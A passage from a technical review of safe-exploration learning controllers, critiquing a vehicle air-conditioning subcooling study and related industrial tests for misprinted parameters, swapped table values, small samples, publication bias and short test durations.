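Each step is proportional to 1/B, and exploration stops when B reaches 170, which is meant to correspond to a distance of 1 bar. With the published settings, ζ = 10 and γ = 0.0005, the stop rule could never trigger, because the method treats every distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001 and B therefore never exceeds 2. Swapping the two settings gives B = 191 at 1 bar, so they are probably misprinted. Anyone who copied the rule into a live controller would need to catch this in a rehearsal.

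The comparison with other exploration methods was simulated, using a performance curve derived from measurements. The safe method took 18 trials and an hour and a half. Random exploration took 25 trials and exploration guided by uncertainty alone took 22, and both broke the pressure limit. But these two methods did not take pressure into account and could choose any setting from 3 to 40 °C, although all settings above 25 °C were unsafe. Some of the safe method's speed must come from searching a smaller range. Because only one result is reported per method, it is uncertain how much faster the safe method is.

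The other two tests were measurements on a real vehicle, on a test bench in a climate chamber.

| | Simulation | Bench, first test | Bench, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure limit | 21 bar | 21 bar | 19 bar |
| Outside temperature | 31 °C | 35 °C | 35 °C |
| Best subcooling | 24 °C | 14.4 °C | 14.4 °C |
| Subcooling the agent chose | 23.7 °C | 15.3 °C | 14.8 °C |
| Subcooling at which the pressure reaches its limit, as published | 25 °C | 21.2 °C | 25.3 °C |

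In both bench tests, the pressure stayed within its limit and the final performance was within 2 per cent of the best. At about five minutes per setting, the eight settings in the first test would have taken about 40 minutes. The last two entries in the bottom row look swapped, because a stricter pressure limit should be reached at a lower setting.

Whichever order is correct, the best setting on the bench was at least 6.8 degrees from the limit. The agent went as far as 18.7 °C, still at least 2.5 degrees from the limit. In the simulation, the best setting was so close to the limit that the stop rule ended the search. The stop rule, which matters most for safety, therefore had its hardest test in the simulation. The simulated search started at 15 °C. If the bench tests did too, the agent began less than a degree from the best setting.

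Garg and colleagues calculate B from the pressure after the system has settled at each setting. A short pressure peak while the set-point is changing would not shorten the next step, so the compressor needs separate protection against it. The researchers plan to study the stability of the closed loop and a wider range of conditions before using the method on the road. The agent stops learning at the end and leaves a fixed rule, so the method calibrates the system before service.

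### How far a few successful tests can go

The bench results come from two runs. If runs were independent and each had the same chance of a violation, two runs without a violation would put the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on that chance at 78 per cent. Ten such runs would lower the limit to 26 per cent. The real risk is probably much lower, but the argument for that has to rest on the model and the margins, because two runs are too few to show it.

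The test sites may also be unrepresentative. The distillation column had an experienced team, a simulator and a working predictive controller. The vehicle stood in a chamber that held weather conditions constant. A plant with poor records, worn valves and no specialist on duty might give different results, and is less likely to host an experiment.

A company has little reason to publish a failed test, especially one that damaged its product. Suppose that 20 out of 100 tests fail, and that companies publish half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures. Readers would then see 40 successes and 2 failures, and estimate a failure rate of about 5 per cent instead of 20. Nobody knows the proportions for probing experiments. Larsson and colleagues' discussion of implementation problems is useful partly because such accounts are uncommon.

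The tests were also too short to reveal slow failures of learning controllers, such as drift and bursting, which can follow long quiet periods. The experiment on the column lasted less than a day, and each controller compared on the server floor ran for about a day. These results support updating a controller in batches with people watching, but they provide almost no evidence for or against letting a controller retune itself unattended for months.

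Test reports would be more useful to other operators if they included the probe, the limits, every abort and the full output record. An engineer could then use the final model to reconstruct the deviation at each sample. In the running example, once the standard error of b is 0.02 and the loop factor is well known, the reconstruction is accurate to about 4 per cent. The engineer could see how often the experiment broke its deviation limit in the early samples, when the model used to enforce that limit was least accurate.
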